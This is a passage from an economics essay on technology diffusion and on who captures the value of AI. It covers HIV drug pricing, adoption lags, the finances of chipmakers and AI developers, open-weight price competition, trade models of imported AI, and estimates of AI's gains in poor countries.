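Patents were only one cause of the delay. President Thabo Mbeki of South Africa doubted that HIV caused AIDS, and his government was slow to provide antiretroviral drugs even when it could get them cheaply. Harvard researchers later estimated that the government's delay led to more than 330,000 deaths between 2000 and 2005.

The drug companies lost little because Africa accounted for only about 1 percent of world drug sales and prices in rich countries stayed high. Their main risk was that cheap pills would be resold in rich countries or that voters there would ask why they paid so much more. India began to grant patents on new medicines in 2005, so poor countries now depend more on companies' willingness to license newer drugs to generic makers. Many companies have licensed HIV drugs, but they have been less willing to do so where middle-income countries are a profitable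 market.

### How to measure a delay of decades

Studies that track many technologies across many countries are a better guide to what usually happens than four famous cases. Comin and Hobijn (2010), in *An Exploration of Technology Diffusion*, studied 15 technologies in 166 countries and found that countries adopted them an average of 45 years after their invention. Comin and Mestieri (2017), in *If Technology Has Arrived Everywhere, Why Has Income Diverged?*, studied 25 technologies in 139 countries and found an average lag of 42 years. The average was 130 years for cotton spindles, 110 for steam and motor ships, and 6 for the internet.

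Comin and Mestieri separated two things that look the same in a single year's statistics. A country may have few telephones because they arrived late, or because they arrived long ago and few people ever used them. The delay is the adoption lag. The second quantity is the intensity of use, which is how much a country uses a technology once it has it. The shape of the growth curve reveals which is which. In simplified form, with separate terms for a country's income and for general trends left out, the equation is

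log of use = a + b × log(years since arrival)

The logarithm of the years since arrival rises by 0.69 between the first year and the second, but by 0.05 between the twentieth and the twenty-first. So a country whose curve is still bending sharply must have received the technology recently, even if the records do not go back to its arrival. After the bend, the curve's height, which depends on a, shows how intensively the country uses the technology.

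Comin and Mestieri compared that height with the average for 17 rich countries they call Western, including Japan. The full equation allows for income, so low intensity means that a country uses less of a technology than expected for its income. The average outside the West was about half the Western level.

The next table follows from the trend lines that they fitted to their estimates.

| Technology invented in | Lag in Western countries | Lag elsewhere | Intensity elsewhere, as a share of the Western level |
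|---|---|---|---|
| 1820 | 37 years | 79 years | 55% |
| 1900 | 20 years | 34 years | 37% |
| 1983 | 11 years | 14 years | 24% |

Comin and Mestieri find that new technologies now reach poor countries only slightly later than rich ones, but the gap in how intensively countries use them has become much wider. Individual technologies vary a lot around these two trends, especially in intensity of use, where the year of invention explains only 11 percent of the variation outside the West. Comin and Mestieri also excluded about a third of their estimates as implausible or imprecise. But both trends held under every change they made to the method, including one that let demand for technology rise faster than income.

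### Why incomes diverged anyway

A delay in adopting new technology leaves a country further behind in income when the newest technology is improving quickly. Before the Industrial Revolution, improvements raised incomes by about 0.2 percent a year, so a country 42.5 years behind the West, the average gap in 1820, was only about 8 percent poorer as a result. At the modern rate of 2 percent, the same delay makes the leading country 2.3 times as rich as the follower. Incomes could therefore diverge in the nineteenth century even though the delay was shrinking.

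The shrinking delay should have brought incomes back together in the twentieth century. To find out why it didn't, Comin and Mestieri put their estimates into a model of economic growth. In the model, the ratio of average income in the West to average income elsewhere grew by a factor of 2.95 between 1820 and 2000, compared with 3.9 in reality. Delays accounted for about half of the model's divergence up to 1900, and the gap in intensity accounted for the rest of the period's divergence. When they held intensity at its pre-industrial level, the ratio in 2000 was almost the same as in 1820.

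So a country can receive every new technology promptly and still fall behind if only a few of its firms and households use it. Comin and Mestieri don't explain why so few do, though they mention possible obstacles, such as a lack of roads for cars and trucks, poor access to credit, or interest groups that use politics to keep a technology out. Their model also takes the pattern of adoption as given, so they can't rule out that weak institutions held back both technology and income.

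In *Five Facts You Need to Know About Technology Diffusion*, Comin, Hobijn and Rovito found that countries' use of a typical technology converges by about 4 percent a year, and three times faster for technologies developed since 1925 than for older ones. Late starters grow quickly at first, which narrows the initial gap in any one technology. Intensity measures the gap that remains after this early growth, so the convergence doesn't rule out lasting differences in intensity. They also found that the same countries tend to lead in one technology after another, which suggests that the obstacles lie more in the countries than in the technologies.

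The divergence may have ended with mobile networks. Fink, Menéndez and Raffo (2026), in *How Do New Technologies Diffuse?*, extended the data to 31 technologies and estimated that developing countries' intensity was 135 percent of the advanced-economy level for 4G, but only 44 percent for the internet. The 4G figure needs caution because the data for 2G, 3G and 4G count everyone who lives within range of a network, whether or not they own a phone or can afford data. Adjusting for income probably also raises the score of a poor country where most people live near a mast. The 4G result does show that companies and governments can build a network quickly in poor countries, which did not happen with landline telephones.

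### Cheap goods or know-how?

In all four cases, other countries gained mostly through lower prices and copying. Gifts were important only for HIV medicines, where taxpayers in rich countries paid for much of the treatment. Nobody abroad had a right to a share of the profits like the one some oil funds give citizens.

This supports the view that poor countries have gained more from cheap goods than from any transfer. When prices fall, anyone who can buy the goods benefits, without a treaty or goodwill. The inventor doesn't have to become less rich either, as the smartphone shows. When Cipla cut the price of HIV treatment by more than 96 percent, it became possible to treat more people than any likely aid budget could have covered at the old price.

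But most African patients could not have paid even $350 for the generic drugs, so without aid the low price would have saved far fewer lives. The generics also existed only because Indian companies already knew how to make them. Know-how mattered in the other cases too. France copied Watt's engine and the United States copied Arkwright's machines, and both built industries on them, while India bought cloth for decades before its own mills opened. Cheaper cloth saves buyers money on each purchase, but a country that can make the cloth, and then the machines, has a better chance of catch-up growth, in which it adopts one method after another from richer countries.

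The view is therefore more convincing about what people in poor countries can buy than about what they earn. The Center for Global Development's *A New Industrial Revolution* makes the related argument that developing countries can benefit from AI without their own leading laboratories or chip factories. This fits the historical record, since many countries profited from steam power and cotton machinery they had not invented. But the argument assumes reliable internet access, and by the paper's figures, only 20 percent of people in low-income countries had used the internet in the previous three months and about 45 percent had electricity.

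## Who is capturing AI's value now?

Apple kept most of the profit from the smartphone partly because its suppliers had to compete for its orders. In AI, the suppliers have had more bargaining power so far. Customers pay for applications, the products they use, and part of the money passes through developers and data-centre owners to chipmakers, as in the Kenyan example. The profits are near the chipmakers' end of this chain.

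| Company | Layer | Quarter | Revenue | Operating profit or loss |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nvidia | Chips | August–October 2025 | $57.0bn | $36.0bn |
| Amazon Web Services | Data centres | July–September 2025 | $33.0bn | $11.4bn |
| Anthropic | Models and applications | July–September 2026 | $17.0bn | −$0.6bn |
| OpenAI | Models and applications | July–September 2026 | about $10bn | −$13.5bn |

The Nvidia and Amazon figures come from the companies' own results and are a year older than the others. Amazon's cloud business earns much of its money from non-AI computing.

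### The developers' finances

Anthropic's sales were twelve times as high in the third quarter of 2026 as a year earlier. Rijo (2026), in *Anthropic swings to $567m Q3 operating loss on $5bn of short-term compute*, reports from the company's amended prospectus that it went from an operating profit of $974 million in the second quarter to a loss of $567 million in the third. Anthropic attributes the loss mainly to $5.0 billion of computing power rented at short notice, which costs far more than capacity booked years ahead, and to a $2.0 billion non-cash charge for matching donations. The short-notice computing cost nearly 30 percent of sales. Nolan (2026), in *Anthropic's growth slowed and costs jumped in the third quarter*, adds that the company would have had a 15 percent margin without stock-based pay and the donation charge.

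Headlines about much larger losses are misleading. Anthropic recorded a net loss of $80.7 billion for the first half of the year, but Mowshowitz (2026) explains in *Anthropic Files Its S-1* that this came from revaluing notes that convert into shares. The notes became more valuable as the company did, and the accounts treat that increase as a cost.

A much larger share of OpenAI's losses is real spending. Its revenue reached $10 billion in the third quarter, according to *OpenAI revenue hits $10bn a quarter as its adjusted losses widen* (Dina, 2026). *OpenAI's Revenue Is Flattening Out Right When It Desperately Needs Growth* (Landymore, 2026) reports an operating loss of $13.5 billion, while *OpenAI's Adjusted Operating Loss Rises to About $10.9 Billion* (EconoTimes, 2026) gives an adjusted loss of about $10.9 billion. Landymore also reports that OpenAI's sales were running at $50 billion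 a year at the end of November, the same as two months earlier.

Investors still value both companies very highly. Anthropic (2026) priced its first public share offering at $83 a share, with trading due to begin on the Nasdaq on 19 November. That price valued the company at $1.5 trillion (Oreskovic, 2026, *Anthropic prices IPO at $83 per share*). The offering raised about $93.5 billion, and a group of chip and cloud companies bought another $26 billion of shares (EconoTimes, 2026, *Anthropic's IPO and Private Placement Generate $119.5 Billion*). By 1 December the shares were trading above $110, which put the company's value near $2 trillion.

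OpenAI has postponed its IPO to 2027, according to Radar Digital's *OpenAI struggles to raise US$ 20 billion and postpones IPO* (2026). It had reportedly raised $11 billion in private funding by early November, at a valuation of $1.25 trillion (Deutscher, 2026, *OpenAI reportedly raises $11B in new funding at $1.25T valuation*).

These prices are harder to justify than the ones Peterson tested in the spring. The two companies' combined valuation has risen from $1.82 trillion to $2.75 trillion, even at Anthropic's offering price. If the sales needed to justify it rise in proportion, the companies would need between $1.1 trillion and $4.2 trillion in yearly sales after ten years. Their sales in the autumn were running at about $118 billion a year.

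### Who owns them

EconoTimes' *Anthropic Filing Projects Amazon at 14.7%, Google at 13.7%* (2026) reports that Amazon would own 14.7 percent of Anthropic after its initial public offering and Google 13.7 percent. At $83 a share, those stakes are worth about $220 billion and $205 billion, and most of that value is profit. Technopolis News' *Amazon and Google to hold nearly 30% of Anthropic after IPO* (2026) reports that the notes Amazon bought in 2023 and 2024 convert into shares at about $2.09 or $5.05 each, so at $83 a share each dollar it lent is worth roughly $40 or $16. Amazon still holds notes that could raise its stake to 23.8 percent.

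Staff have profited too. Anthropic's finance chief disclosed in *SEC Form 4* (Rao, 2026) that he had used his stock options to buy 830,000 shares at $1.30 each and sold them the same day for $90 to $92 each, gaining about $74 million before tax.

Control of Anthropic is separate from the claim on its profits. According to Anthropic's *Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026), a company formed by the founders holds 50.1 percent of the votes on most matters through a single share with no right to profits. A trust whose members have no financial stake elects most of the board. Amazon and Google hold non-voting shares.

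OpenAI publishes less about its owners. In October 2025, when it ended the cap on its investors' profits, it said its non-profit foundation held about 26 percent of the company and Microsoft about 27 percent. Staff and other investors, including the Japanese company SoftBank, held the rest. Later funding rounds have changed these shares.

Most of the large owners are therefore American, but their shareholders live all over the world. Foreign investors, mostly in rich countries, own roughly a fifth of American shares. State-owned funds have also invested directly in AI, with GIC of Singapore, the Qatar Investment Authority and MGX of Abu Dhabi taking part in Anthropic's private funding rounds. Few people in poor countries own any of these investments.

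About a third of Anthropic's 2025 revenue came from outside the United States, according to Eastmoney's *Anthropic IPO文件显示 Anthropic 2025年约三分之一营收来自美国以外市场* (2026). If that share held, foreign customers paid the company about $11 billion in the first nine months of 2026.

### Why the suppliers earn so much

AI developers have few alternatives if they find Nvidia's prices too high. OECD's *Artificial Intelligence markets* puts Nvidia's share of the market for graphics processors, the main type of AI chip, at 90 percent in 2023, and the three largest cloud companies' share of the cloud market at 74 percent. Nvidia in turn depends on the Taiwanese manufacturer TSMC. In *Three theses on AI value capture*, Garicano and Saa-Requejo cite an industry estimate that AI chips' share of TSMC's most sought-after production capacity will rise from 9 percent in 2025 to 60 percent in 2026 and 90 percent in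 2027. They argue that the rents are going to TSMC, Nvidia and the three companies that make most of the world's memory chips, two of which are Korean.

Anthropic has committed to spending about $895 billion, nearly all of it on computing. That equals 13 years of sales at its third-quarter rate. About $121 billion of the total is for Google's cloud, and Anthropic has also pledged to spend more than $100 billion on Amazon's over ten years. Williams (2026), in *Anthropic's financials are surprisingly strong*, calculates that the company's yearly revenue must reach hundreds of billions of dollars to pay for its commitments.

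Amazon and Google earn money from Anthropic by renting it computers, owning its shares and taking a fee when customers buy its models through their online marketplaces. Sales through these marketplaces brought in 44 percent of Anthropic's revenue in the first nine months of 2026. Amazon and Google also sell competing models.

The suppliers' current profits make their income look more secure than it is. Some of the money that Anthropic will spend on chips and cloud services came from the chip and cloud companies that bought its shares in November. If the developers' sales stop growing, these suppliers could lose both a customer and the value of their investment. The data-centre owners are the most exposed, because they are building ahead of demand. The OECD expects the five largest American technology companies to spend $660 billion on capital investment in 2026, up from $400 billion in 2025.

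### The case that developers' rents will last

Anton Korinek and Jai Vipra argue in *Concentrating Intelligence* that the market for large models tends toward concentration. Training a model costs the same however many people use it. If training costs $10 billion a year and serving each customer costs $50, a developer with 200 million customers breaks even at $100 per customer, but a rival with 20 million has to charge $550. The larger developer can undercut the smaller one and still have money left for the next model.

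Data could widen the gap, since a developer with more users sees more of what its models get wrong. This advantage is probably weaker than it was for search engines. Garicano and Saa-Requejo point out that companies usually keep their own data and forbid developers to train on it.

Customers may also stay with a provider out of habit or because switching is a nuisance. The survey *Platform Choice, Trust, and Privacy in the Consumer AI Assistant Market* (2026) found that people know many AI assistants but mostly name one of a few as their main one. Meta AI, DeepSeek and Perplexity were each named by at most about 1 percent. Anthropic receives 55 percent of business spending on direct access to language models, nearly twice OpenAI's share.

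The most important possibility is that a developer's models speed up research on their successors, which could leave rivals unable to catch up with the leader. Mowshowitz reads Anthropic's prospectus as making this the core of the company's business plan. In the November amendment, Anthropic went further and warned that its models may "imminently" meet its internal definition of dramatically accelerated progress due to AI.

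Faster research would not by itself produce lasting rents, because every leading developer is trying to speed up its research. If all of them speed up equally, customers get better models sooner and competition is as fierce as before. The rents would last if one developer sped up well before the others, or if it kept its best model for its own research and sold only weaker ones.

### Falling prices and the open-weight ceiling

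So far, competition among developers has increased. The OECD counted 9 developers of language models for tasks such as reasoning and coding in January 2024 and 47 in April 2026. The number of available text models rose from 22 to 453. The OECD also found that the number of developers offering the best performance for a given price rose from two to eight in three years, and that each usually held its place for only a few months.

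Adjusted for quality, prices fell by nearly 80 percent between January 2024 and April 2026, roughly halving every year. Customers' bills may not have fallen, because an AI agent, which carries out a task in many steps, uses far more tokens (the small pieces of text developers charge for) than a chatbot answering one question. If the price per token drops by 80 percent but a task uses twenty times as many tokens, the task costs four times as much.

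Open-weight models limit what the leading AI companies can charge, because hosting companies compete to offer these models at little more than the cost of computing. In spring 2026, Garicano and Saa-Requejo compared the most used Chinese model, MiniMax M2.5, with a leading model, Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6. MiniMax cost $1.15 per million tokens of output, while Claude cost $25, about 22 times as much.

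How tight this ceiling is depends on the job. Suppose that each attempt at a task uses a million tokens, that the leading model succeeds 90 percent of the time and that the open-weight model succeeds 80 percent of the time. If a success is worth V dollars to the customer, the most the leader can charge is

P = 1.15 + (0.90 − 0.80) × V

A customer would pay at most $6.15 for a task worth $50, and so would reject the $25 model. For a task worth $1,000, the limit rises to $101.15, which makes the $25 model a bargain. Open-weight models therefore protect customers with simple or low-value work much better than they protect customers whose work needs the best model.

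The ceiling also rises if open-weight models fall behind. In a reply to Garicano and Saa-Requejo, someone who co-wrote a proposal for a European public AI laboratory argued that Chinese models were already falling behind, citing a US government evaluation of DeepSeek V4 Pro.

Anthropic's accounts suggest that competition had only a modest effect on its prices in the summer of 2026. Nolan reports that discounts and price cuts on new models reduced the company's revenue growth between the second and third quarters by about $600 million. Without them, its third-quarter revenue would have been about 3.5 percent higher.

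Open-weight models spread value to people outside the home countries, even those who never use one, by pushing down the price of other models. They also let a local company keep the hosting business and adapt a model to a local language. Their weakness is funding. A developer that gives its model away has to pay for training with money it earns elsewhere or gets from a backer, and either the developer or the backer could decide to stop.

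### Moving into applications

Narayanan and Kapur, in *Up the Stack*, expect developers to make little money selling access to models. They base this on the Bertrand paradox, a standard result in economics. If two companies sell the same product and each spends $4 to provide it, the one charging $10 loses every customer to the one charging $9, and they keep undercutting each other until the price reaches $4. They think models fit this description unusually well, since several developers offer similar quality at similar cost and customers can switch easily.

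They also looked at six earlier industries that needed huge investment, including railways, electricity and airlines. The companies that built the capacity usually kept little of the value. In the late 1990s, telecom companies laid so much fibre that prices crashed and shareholders lost about $2 trillion. The exceptions were cloud computing, where companies made it hard for customers to leave, and advanced chipmaking, where TSMC came close to a monopoly.

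A weaker part of Narayanan and Kapur's case is their calculation that, at a net margin of 5 percent, the industry would need $16 trillion to $32 trillion in yearly revenue to recoup investments of $4 trillion to $8 trillion over five years. Companies normally deduct the cost of their equipment as it wears out before they calculate net profit. A company with a 5 percent net margin has therefore already recovered that year's share of the investment, so the required revenue is much lower.

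Narayanan and Kapur expect developers to overcome their weak finances by selling applications and "digital workers" that become part of a customer's business. An agent that has worked in a company for two years has stored the company's documents, learned its procedures and connected to its other software. The customer would have to rebuild all of this to switch to a rival, even one with an equally good model, and its staff may have forgotten how to do the work without the agent. Business software companies have used similar forms of lock-in to keep gross margins of 75 percent or more for decades.

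Developers have started on this, but it is hard to tell how far they have got. ChatGPT brings in most of OpenAI's revenue. Most of Anthropic's revenue still comes from token charges, according to MarketWatch's *Behind Anthropic's 1,127% revenue surge* (2026), but this includes tokens that customers use inside Anthropic's own applications. Anthropic also says its existing customers spend about nine times as much as they did a year earlier. That shows strong demand, but it doesn't show whether those customers are free to leave.

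Garicano and Saa-Requejo expect much of this value to go instead to the firms that reorganise their work around AI. They argue that a lack of intelligence rarely holds an organisation back. A tax office can already use AI to spot suspicious returns, but officials still have to justify each decision in law and defend it on appeal. If this argument is right, a well-run firm in any country can earn a large part of the gains using somebody else's model. But this requires developers to keep competing, because a firm locked in to one supplier would have to share its gains with that supplier by paying higher prices.

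### What users gain

The most cited estimate is that American adults gained $172 billion a year from generative AI by March 2026, on top of what they paid. It comes from *What is Generative AI Worth?*, a working paper by the Stanford economist Erik Brynjolfsson and colleagues. They asked people how much money they would want in return for giving up all AI chatbots for one month. The average answer was $124.50, and the researchers estimated that 115 million adults used the tools:

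$124.50 × 12 months × 115 million = $172 billion

The average for July 2025 was $98. The researchers applied that monthly figure to their estimate of 82.3 million users in 2024, which gave $97 billion for the year. Marginal Revolution's *The consumer surplus from AI* (2025) quotes a newspaper article in which two of the researchers compared this with about $7 billion in American revenue for four AI companies. Users therefore got about 93 percent of the combined total, though this calculation overstates the companies' share because it counts their revenue rather than their profit.

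The average depends heavily on a minority of enthusiasts. Collis, one of the researchers, has published results from an earlier survey showing the share of users who preferred to keep AI at each price.

| Monthly payment offered | Users who preferred to keep AI |
|---|---|
| $1 | 56% |
| $3 | 51% |
| $7 | 47% |
| $20 | 42% |
| $55 | 28% |
| $150 | 28% |
| $400 | 12% |

Joining these points with straight lines and measuring the area underneath gives an average of about $98. Half of that average comes from the range between $150 and $400, so the average depends on how seriously people took two large hypothetical offers. Nearly half of users would have given up AI for $3, and the median answer in March 2026 was $11.40.

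The blogger stevenc81, in *What AI is actually worth*, argues that the true figure is about $25 billion. His best objection is that people demand much more to give something up than they would pay to get it. Across many studies the ratio is about seven to one, and dividing the $172 billion by seven gives roughly his figure. *Using Massive Online Choice Experiments to Measure Changes in Well-being*, the paper that introduced the survey method, compared it with experiments that gave people a reason to answer truthfully. But people in those experiments were also asked to give something up, so the comparison does not remove this gap.

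Some of his other objections are weaker. He notes that only about 5.6 percent of ChatGPT's weekly users pay for it, though the cheapest plan he counts costs $20 a month. But the others can use the free version, so their refusal shows only that the upgrade isn't worth $20 a month to them. He also multiplies the median by the number of users to get a total of $16 billion, but this is a mistake because the median doesn't reflect how much the keenest users gain.

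The sample may also push the figure up. Stanford Digital Economy Lab's *What is generative AI worth?* explains that the researchers recruited people through Prolific, which pays people to take part in studies, and matched them to the population by age, gender and ethnicity. People who do paid tasks online probably use AI more than others of the same age. But the estimate leaves out most of the gains to businesses and everyone outside the United States. A figure between $25 billion and $172 billion seems reasonable for American consumers.

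### Who is ahead

Among the companies, chipmakers are clearly capturing the most value. Nvidia's operating profit in one quarter of 2025 was more than twice Anthropic's revenue in its best quarter. Amazon and Google come next, because they profit both from supplying AI developers and from owning shares in them.

Users have gained more than the developers so far. Even $25 billion a year is more than the developers have earned, since together they are making losses. But the developers' shareholders have gained hundreds of billions of dollars on paper, and they can sell their shares now. A valuation covers all the profits that investors expect in future, so it has to be compared with users' future gains too. At Nordhaus's discount and growth rates, $172 billion a year is worth about $2.5 trillion today, slightly less than the two developers' combined valuation. Users' gains would be worth more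 than that valuation if they grew as fast as investors expect the companies' sales to grow.

The developers' position would improve quickly if they could replace short-notice computing with cheaper long-term capacity while holding their prices. Anthropic expects to make that switch, but its ability to hold prices depends mainly on how closely its rivals and the open-weight models keep up. Rules that let customers move an agent's stored memory and procedures to another supplier would help keep prices down, and Narayanan and Kapur argue that governments should set such rules before customers are locked in. A better supply of chips would shift profits away from Nvidia and TSMC, but customers would benefit only if developers still had to compete for their business.

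## What happens to countries that buy their AI from abroad?

When machine-made cloth reached India, buyers saved money and many spinners lost their work. A country that imports AI faces a similar trade-off. Its firms cut costs, but some workers lose their jobs and part of the saving goes abroad in fees. Whether the country gains overall depends largely on how much suppliers can charge and what the displaced workers do next.

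### Why cheaper AI raises income in a simple trade model

Athey and Scott Morton (2025), in *Artificial Intelligence, Competition, and Welfare*, treat AI as an imported input and begin with a standard trade model. A small country makes two goods, A and B, and sells both at fixed world prices. Only B uses AI. If Y is national income, p is the price of a unit of AI and M is the number of units the country imports, then

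dY/dp = −M

A country that imports 1,000 units therefore gains $1,000 when the price falls by $1. Workers whom AI replaces in B do not reduce this gain, because they can move to A and the world will buy whatever they make there at the same price.

Some workers still lose. A uses no AI and its price is fixed, so its wage cost per unit can't change. If either skilled or unskilled wages rise, the other has to fall. A higher AI price would usually help the group that cheap AI has hurt, much as a tariff helps workers who compete with imports. But Athey and Scott Morton describe an exception they call "double harm". When AI is cheap enough to replace both kinds of worker, unskilled workers can earn less than they did before AI arrived. They can then lose again if the supplier raises the price of AI, because B shrinks and needs fewer of them.

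### How a country can end up worse off

The main model drops the assumption that the world will buy everything a country produces at a fixed price. Instead, both goods sell only at home, where customers value each extra unit less than the last. This assumption fits haircuts and nursing care, which nobody exports. It may also fit call centres, if every country adopts AI at once and the world price of call-centre services falls.

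Sector B now consists of many firms with slightly different products. Each pays a fixed licence fee to its own government, which hands the money to households. A firm that adopts AI stops using unskilled labour altogether, so the unskilled workers crowd into A and their wages fall. The firm also pays the foreign supplier two fees. It pays a usage fee on every unit it produces, much like a price per token, and a fixed access fee, much like a subscription. If N firms produce Q units in total and the access fee is φ, the money that leaves the country is

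outflow = φN + pQ

National income consists of wages and licence fees, so it includes none of this outflow.

Each firm adopts AI if that raises its own profit. It ignores the fall in other people's wages, and it has no reason to care whether its money goes to a local worker or a foreign supplier. Every firm can therefore make a sensible choice while the country becomes poorer. Athey and Scott Morton compare living standards W with AI (subscript 1) and without it (subscript 0):

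W₁/W₀ = (m₀/m₁)^α × (F/(F + φ))^(α/(σ − 1)) × (Y₁/Y₀)

Here m is the cost of producing a unit of B, F is the licence fee, α is the share of income that households spend on B, and σ measures how readily customers switch between firms. The first term is the gain from cheaper products, the second is the loss of choice when access fees drive firms out of business, and the third is the change in income. The published formula leaves out the smaller effect of a poorer country supporting fewer firms. Including it raises the third term to the power 1 + α/(σ − 1), as in the example that follows.

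### An example with two fees

Suppose households spend half their income on B and σ is 3. Before AI, a unit of B costs $100 to produce, with $20 going to skilled workers and $80 to unskilled workers. In A, skilled workers receive 40 percent of the wage bill. AI replaces the unskilled work in B, and the supplier has no costs. These numbers are invented, but the results follow from the model's equations. Apart from the fees in the first two columns, every figure is an index or a share, with the country without AI set at 100.

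| | Usage fee per unit | Access fee | Money sent abroad, as % of income before AI | National income | Number of firms | Real unskilled wage | Living standards |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| No AI | – | – | 0 | 100 | 100 | 100 | 100 |
| Competing suppliers | $10 | None | 7 | 106 | 106 | 92 | 153.6 |
| Monopolist, usage fee only | $61 | None | 22 | 100 | 100 | 80 | 104.6 |
| Monopolist, both fees | $43 | Half the licence fee | 23 | 94 | 63 | 77 | 97.3 |
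| Monopolist, usage fee capped | $32 | Equal to the licence fee | 23 | 92 | 46 | 75 | 94.5 |

When AI suppliers compete, the country's living standards rise by more than half, although unskilled workers' real wages fall by 8 percent. A monopolist that charges only for usage takes most of the gain. When it can charge both fees, its most profitable combination leaves the country 2.7 percent worse off than without AI and cuts unskilled workers' real wages by 23 percent.

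The monopolist can't charge whatever it likes, because a firm can always go back to human workers. The highest usage fee that firms will accept is

p = m* × (F/(F + φ))^(1/(σ − 1)) − c

where m* is the unit cost of a firm that goes back and c is the cost of the skilled labour that a firm needs even with AI. With no access fee this is $91 − $30 = $61. With an access fee of half the licence fee it is $91 × 0.816 − $31, or about $43. Raising one fee lowers the limit on the other.

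This is why a cap on one fee can fail. If the government capped the usage fee at $32 and the access fee stayed the same, living standards would rise to 105.5. But the cap makes AI a better deal for firms, so the monopolist can double the access fee without any of them giving up AI. More firms close, and the country ends up worse off than before the cap. In this example, banning the access fee would work much better. The monopolist would raise its usage fee to $61, but living standards would still be 4.6 percent higher than without AI. Athey and Scott Morton conclude that a government should regulate both fees and also help displaced workers into productive jobs. The two policies belong together because better jobs for displaced workers raise the cost of hiring them back, which lets an unregulated supplier charge more.

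The losses in the example depend on the licence fee, which stays in the country and requires no work from anyone. The access fee drives out the firms that pay this licence fee. A country whose firms contribute less at home would lose less from the access fee. However, the example assumes that everyone who loses a job in B finds one in A. If unemployment lasted, even a usage fee alone could leave the country worse off.

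For now, most buyers are probably closer to the second row of the table than to the last two, because developers still compete with each other and with open-weight models. The risk is that this changes once firms depend on AI. Athey and Scott Morton warn that a country may lose skills and suppliers that are expensive to rebuild, which would weaken its position in later price negotiations. They also warn that regulating too hard could reduce the incentive to develop better AI.

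### Where people use AI, and what it saves them

A country can't gain much from AI that few of its people use. *Aggregate Gains from AI and Their Distribution* (Fan and Nguyen, 2026), an IMF working paper, estimates the gains from AI using five waves of data that Anthropic published about its Claude models. Each wave covers about a million conversations, and the last three, from August 2025 to February 2026, show which countries the conversations came from.

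Anthropic's software matched each conversation to a work task, such as modifying existing software. Claude then estimated how long the task would take with and without AI. Fan and Nguyen multiplied the hours saved by the local wage for that type of work and scaled the result up from Claude to all AI services. They assumed that people have 200 million Claude conversations a week and that Claude has a quarter of the market, which gives 800 million conversations a week in total. Their worked example for software changes, at American wages, goes like this:

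0.04276 × 800 million conversations × 3.24 hours × $50.89 × 52 weeks = $293 billion a year

The time saved across all tasks in 86 countries, valued at each country's own wages, was worth $2.7 trillion a year, or 3.4 percent of their combined GDP. It was worth 4.2 percent of GDP in high-income countries, about 0.6 percent in middle-income countries and 0.1 percent in low-income ones. High-income countries received 96 percent of the total. A saved hour is worth fewer dollars in Uganda than in Britain because wages are lower, but low wages explain much less of the gap in shares of GDP, because GDP is also low where wages are low.

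Fan and Nguyen also measured how the gains are divided within countries. Their concentration index is zero when each occupation's share of the time saved matches its share of employment, and it approaches one as the best-paid occupations get nearly all of it. The index was 0.49 in the United States, 0.78 in Kenya, 0.84 in India and 0.98 in Tanzania. Even in the United States, professionals made up 23 percent of workers and received 84 percent of the time saved. Of the 81 countries with data for all three waves, the index fell in 23 between August and November 2025, and in 43 over the next three months.

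The $2.7 trillion figure is a rough estimate that ranges from $1.6 trillion to $6.1 trillion, depending on the assumptions about Claude's use and market share. The data cover only web chats with Claude, so they leave out most business use through software connections, and they exclude China, where Anthropic does not operate. The method also counts every conversation as work that someone would otherwise have paid for. Helping a student with coursework, for example, counts as about two and a half hours of an education worker's time, though few students would have hired a tutor.

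Another limitation especially affects poor countries. To protect privacy, Anthropic withholds tasks that appear only a few times in a country's data. Countries with few users lose more tasks, and the common ones that remain, such as coding, tend to be professional work. This rule may explain part of the extreme concentration in places like Tanzania.

The estimate also leaves out what users pay, which so far seems to be a small part of the value. In the autumn of 2026, the combined sales of OpenAI and Anthropic were running at about 4 percent of $2.7 trillion, though those sales include business use that the estimate excludes. Poor countries currently gain little mainly because they use little AI, and high fees are a smaller problem.

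### Why access is not enough

The World Bank's *World Development Report 2026* (2026) reports that nearly a quarter of internet users in high-income countries used ChatGPT in April 2025. In low-income countries only 0.7 percent did, compared with 4.7 percent in the lower-middle-income group and 5.8 percent in the upper-middle-income group. These figures come from web traffic, which counts some people twice and misses most use in China. Only about a fifth of people in low-income countries had recently been online, so roughly one person in 700 there used ChatGPT.

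People in poor countries use AI less partly because those countries have fewer office jobs. Economists call a job "exposed" if AI could do or speed up many of its tasks. Exposure is about three times as high in high-income countries as in low-income ones, but internet users in high-income countries are 36 times as likely to use ChatGPT. The difference in jobs therefore explains only a small part of the difference in use.

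*AI Offers Lifeline to Developing Economies in an Era of Weak Growth* (2026), a World Bank statement released with the report, distinguishes exposure to AI that is good for workers from exposure that is bad for them.

| | Low- and middle-income countries | High-income countries |
|---|---|---|
| Jobs at risk of automation | 4.5% | 14.2% |
| Jobs that AI could make more productive | 16.2% | 18.7% |

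By these figures, developing countries have nearly as much to gain as rich countries and much less to lose. Early evidence on jobs is consistent with this. A study of 84 economies, cited by the World Bank, found that advertisements for the most replaceable jobs fell clearly in high-income countries after ChatGPT's release, while the fall elsewhere was small and statistically insignificant. The exceptions are places that sell office work abroad. In South Asia, monthly listings fell by about 20 percent for the office jobs that are most exposed to AI and easily replaced by it. The Philippines employs about 1.3 million people in call centres and similar services, and few other jobs there pay as well. These workers are the nearest real equivalent to the displaced workers in Athey and Scott Morton's model.

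The gains are harder to get than the table suggests. The World Bank surveyed firms with at least five workers in India, Jordan, Kenya, Mexico, Nigeria and Thailand. About 20 percent had recently used an AI chatbot, compared with 34 percent in the United States. But only 10 percent used AI agents or automated a process with AI, compared with 24 percent of American firms. Earlier technologies also arrived quickly but were used only in shallow ways.

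Even firms that use AI do not always benefit. In Kenya, an AI mentor for small businesses raised the performance of firms that were already doing well and lowered that of struggling ones. The stronger owners asked for advice that fitted their business, while the weaker ones followed generic suggestions. Imam and Temple (2026), in *Relative Development and the Intelligence Divide*, call this kind of problem a "conversion gap", in which people can obtain the technology but can't turn it into output. They estimate that countries with below-median education and skills take an average of 79 years to leave the lowest productivity group, compared with 28 years for those above the median. They don't claim that schooling alone causes the difference.

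Imported AI can produce better results when someone adapts it to its users. Rori, a maths tutor that works by text message, runs on a large model in the cloud and costs about $5 per student. In a randomised trial in Ghana, it raised maths scores by about as much as a year of schooling. But many schools could not use it, because nearly a third of rural schools in sub-Saharan Africa lack reliable electricity and more than two thirds lack dependable internet access.

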